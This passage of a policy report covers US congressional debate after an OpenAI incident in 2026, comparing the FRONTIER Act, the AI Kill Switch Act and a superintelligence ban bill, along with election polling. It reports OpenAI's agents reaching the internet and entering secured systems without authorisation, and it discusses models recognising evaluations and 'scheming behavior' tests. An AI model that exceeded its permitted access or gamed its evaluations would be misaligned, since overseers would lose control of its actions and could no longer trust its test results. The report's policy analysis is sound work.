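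The developers' calls are hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, since a company that wants to sell more AI gains little by asking for less of it. They also commit nobody to much. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so the developers have a reason to want a rule that binds them all. MIRI had complained that officials trust the companies while the companies count on regulation. By September the companies were publicly asking for help, but the Speaker wanted more time.

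On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to the leaders of both parties, asking Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). They warned that Congress might not receive another. They also noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack for about a week, and said that Congress could not rely on risky tests and whichever incidents companies chose to report.

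On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government, independent audits and freedom for states to set stricter rules. The same day, 107 House Democrats, about a quarter of the chamber, asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. He instead cancelled Thursday's votes, and the House left a day early for a recess that lasted until after the November elections.

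The ten signatories are weak evidence about the House as a whole, because several were already its leading voices on AI. They had also disagreed with each other. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in June Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and others said that the draft by Obernolte and Trahan "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Three months later, Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan all signed the same letter. The breach seems to have persuaded them that passing legislation was urgent, without settling their disagreement about what it should contain.

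### The three main bills

The two July bills and a third from September would work very differently.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |
| Introduced in 2026 | 23 July | 23 July | September |
| Main duty of developers | Follow a published safety framework, undergo audits, report incidents | Keep a working way to shut their systems down | Never build superintelligence; pause the most advanced work until new rules exist |
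| Who could stop a model | The commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | The homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, by refusing approval |
| Position on 1 December | Not passed; under revision | Not passed | Not passed |

The FRONTIER Act borrows its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, with small changes, but goes considerably further. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets companies set their own. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and the fine for most violations would be up to $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

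The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. The organisation could inspect a company's records at any time. It would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, which the Illinois auditors do not have to do. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

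Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verification organisation must explain how its methods will keep up with new models, and it loses its licence if technology makes them obsolete. If models learned to recognise its tests, a problem known as evaluation awareness, the under secretary would have grounds to revoke the licence, but somebody would first have to discover that the tests no longer worked. No American state law has a similar provision.

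The bill has a weaker definition of "good enough", under which a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce benefits worth $500 billion and puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the precautions would be acceptable. Many people would refuse that gamble, and nobody knows how to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe.

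Another flaw is that the under secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

Most of the FRONTIER Act's powers depend on somebody knowing that there is a problem. OpenAI did not know about the July attack until it was over, so an emergency order would have come too late, and the limited damage might not have justified one anyway. The bill's reporting duty looks more useful. SB 53 counts a loss of control as reportable only if it kills or injures someone, but the FRONTIER Act drops that condition. OpenAI might therefore have had to report what its staff saw in May, when agents first reached the internet without permission, and that information could have reached the people who handled the outage in July. But the bill does not define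 "loss of control", so a company's lawyers would have some room to argue that an incident did not qualify.

The AI Kill Switch Act would have helped less, because it has the same weakness as the kill switch proposed in Britain. OpenAI could stop its agents, and began doing so on the day its alarm went off, but until then it did not know they needed stopping.

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas might have prevented the attack, because it would pause development of the most advanced systems. They unveiled it on 23 September with the support of some current employees of AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that advanced models would then need federal approval before deployment, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The approval requirement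 would put the burden of proof on developers, as Barnett's critics want.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. According to the Los Angeles Times, it covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists other criteria, including the capacity to speed up AI research and the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July. If meeting a few such criteria were enough, the permanent ban might cover existing models, and the bill's sponsors would have to explain to businesses why they were losing tools they use every day.

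Senators from both parties had proposed compulsory tests for deception well before the breach. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test every frontier model before release, including for "scheming behavior." Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that a developer who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. But because the tests were tied to release, the bill would not have prevented an attack by a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

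### The quarrel over state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. It was written with the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind.

Technology companies strongly want federal law to override state AI laws, arguing that one rulebook is cheaper to follow than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

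The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in most respects, so giving up SB 53 for it might be a fair trade for someone who cares only about catastrophe. But a federal ceiling would prevent states from making improvements like the compulsory audits Illinois added to California's model within a year of SB 53's passage. Since nobody knows which rules will work, it seems unwise to leave all the revisions to Congress.

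On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that would change the federal law from a ceiling on state laws to a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, the development that most worries AISI's directors. Her changes improved the bill on safety, but Obernolte, its Republican author, had not agreed to them, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

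### What the voters asked for

In an NBC exit poll at the elections of 3 November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. If so, it is unclear what voters want lawmakers to do.

The question seems to have combined two subjects, so a voter furious about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction would both have counted towards the 56%. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the question as being about data centres alone and break the total into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". Voters could also call any number of issues crucial, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy came higher.

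A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives better evidence of what people had in mind. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When opponents were asked to explain why in their own words, 28% of the answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Some of that 13% may fear a catastrophe, but others presumably fear for their jobs or dislike billionaires. The survey also came before Coxon's post, so it could have missed a later rise in concern.

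Some evidence points the other way. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose local data centres. For some people, voting against a data centre may have been the only way to vote against AI. But "harm" is as vague as "factor", and Axios observed in September that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction.

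Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, such as construction bans and energy limits, and the industry lost all but one, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Measures like these may slow AI development slightly, unless the projects move to another state. They do not affect what a company trains in the data centres it already has.

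Politicians can therefore satisfy most of these voters without passing any law on frontier models. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election, but the vote shows that the two parties can cooperate on AI when the subject is electricity.

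The 56% figure and the Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, suggest that few voters would probably punish a member of Congress for supporting strict rules. Neither is evidence that many voters would punish a member for letting the FRONTIER Act die.

The election may matter more for whom it sent to Washington. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Democrats will also control the committees from January, so they can call the hearings and issue the subpoenas that they could only request in August. Several Democrats have promised to investigate whether AI companies disclose their safety incidents. OpenAI would then have to answer questions that METR and Redwood had no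 mandate to ask about what happened in May.

### Attention without a law

In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs include Don Beyer, who led the "warning shots" letter, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It has more than two dozen members, about 6% of the House. When an AI system goes wrong, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and tell Congress. As an informal group, it cannot compel anyone to talk to it, but Congress had no group with this job in July.

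This episode gives Barnett's supporters considerable support. A breach that caused limited damage led within ten weeks to a Republican senator's inquiry, a letter from members of both parties and a request by a quarter of the House to stay in Washington and vote. Members of Congress were now writing letters about loss of control, which the survey of local officials in 2022 and 2023 had not listed among AI's possible effects. Members themselves invoked the idea of a warning shot, and they understood that the point was to act before the next one.

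By 1 December, 133 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed none of the three bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package in July and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Those bills did not include the main safety provisions, which had gone to another committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but by then Trahan was rewriting the bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

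The election year only partly excuses Congress's delay. In 1962 Congress also faced elections in November, and it finished the drug law 87 days after The Washington Post told Frances Kelsey's story. On that schedule the FRONTIER Act would have become law by 16 October 2026, when the House was away campaigning. The obvious difference is that thalidomide had injured thousands of children, and people had seen photographs of them.

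The numbers of signatures also suggest that concern about AI was more widespread than agreement on what to do about it. While 107 Democrats signed a letter asking for a vote on safeguards in general, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, up from five in July. Many of the Democrats may have objected to the bill's treatment of state laws. Even so, signing a letter that asks for safeguards is much easier than supporting a specific bill with specific drawbacks.

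The fire-alarm argument explains part of the delay. Trump and Johnson disputed how dangerous or urgent the problem was, as Yudkowsky would have expected after any ambiguous warning. But the argument doesn't explain why Obernolte and Trahan, who agreed that the warning was real, could not settle on a text. They disagreed about states' rights, a dispute Congress has had over many other industries. Committees were also protecting their jurisdiction. The original draft would have gone to as many as eight of them, and after the election some of their incoming leaders lobbied against a single AI panel because it would take work away from their committees.

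These are ordinary reasons for a bill to fail, and more evidence of danger would not remove them. They also delay the bill, which has little time to spare. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its original form in January 2027, developers would not have to publish their frameworks or undergo their first audits until January 2028.
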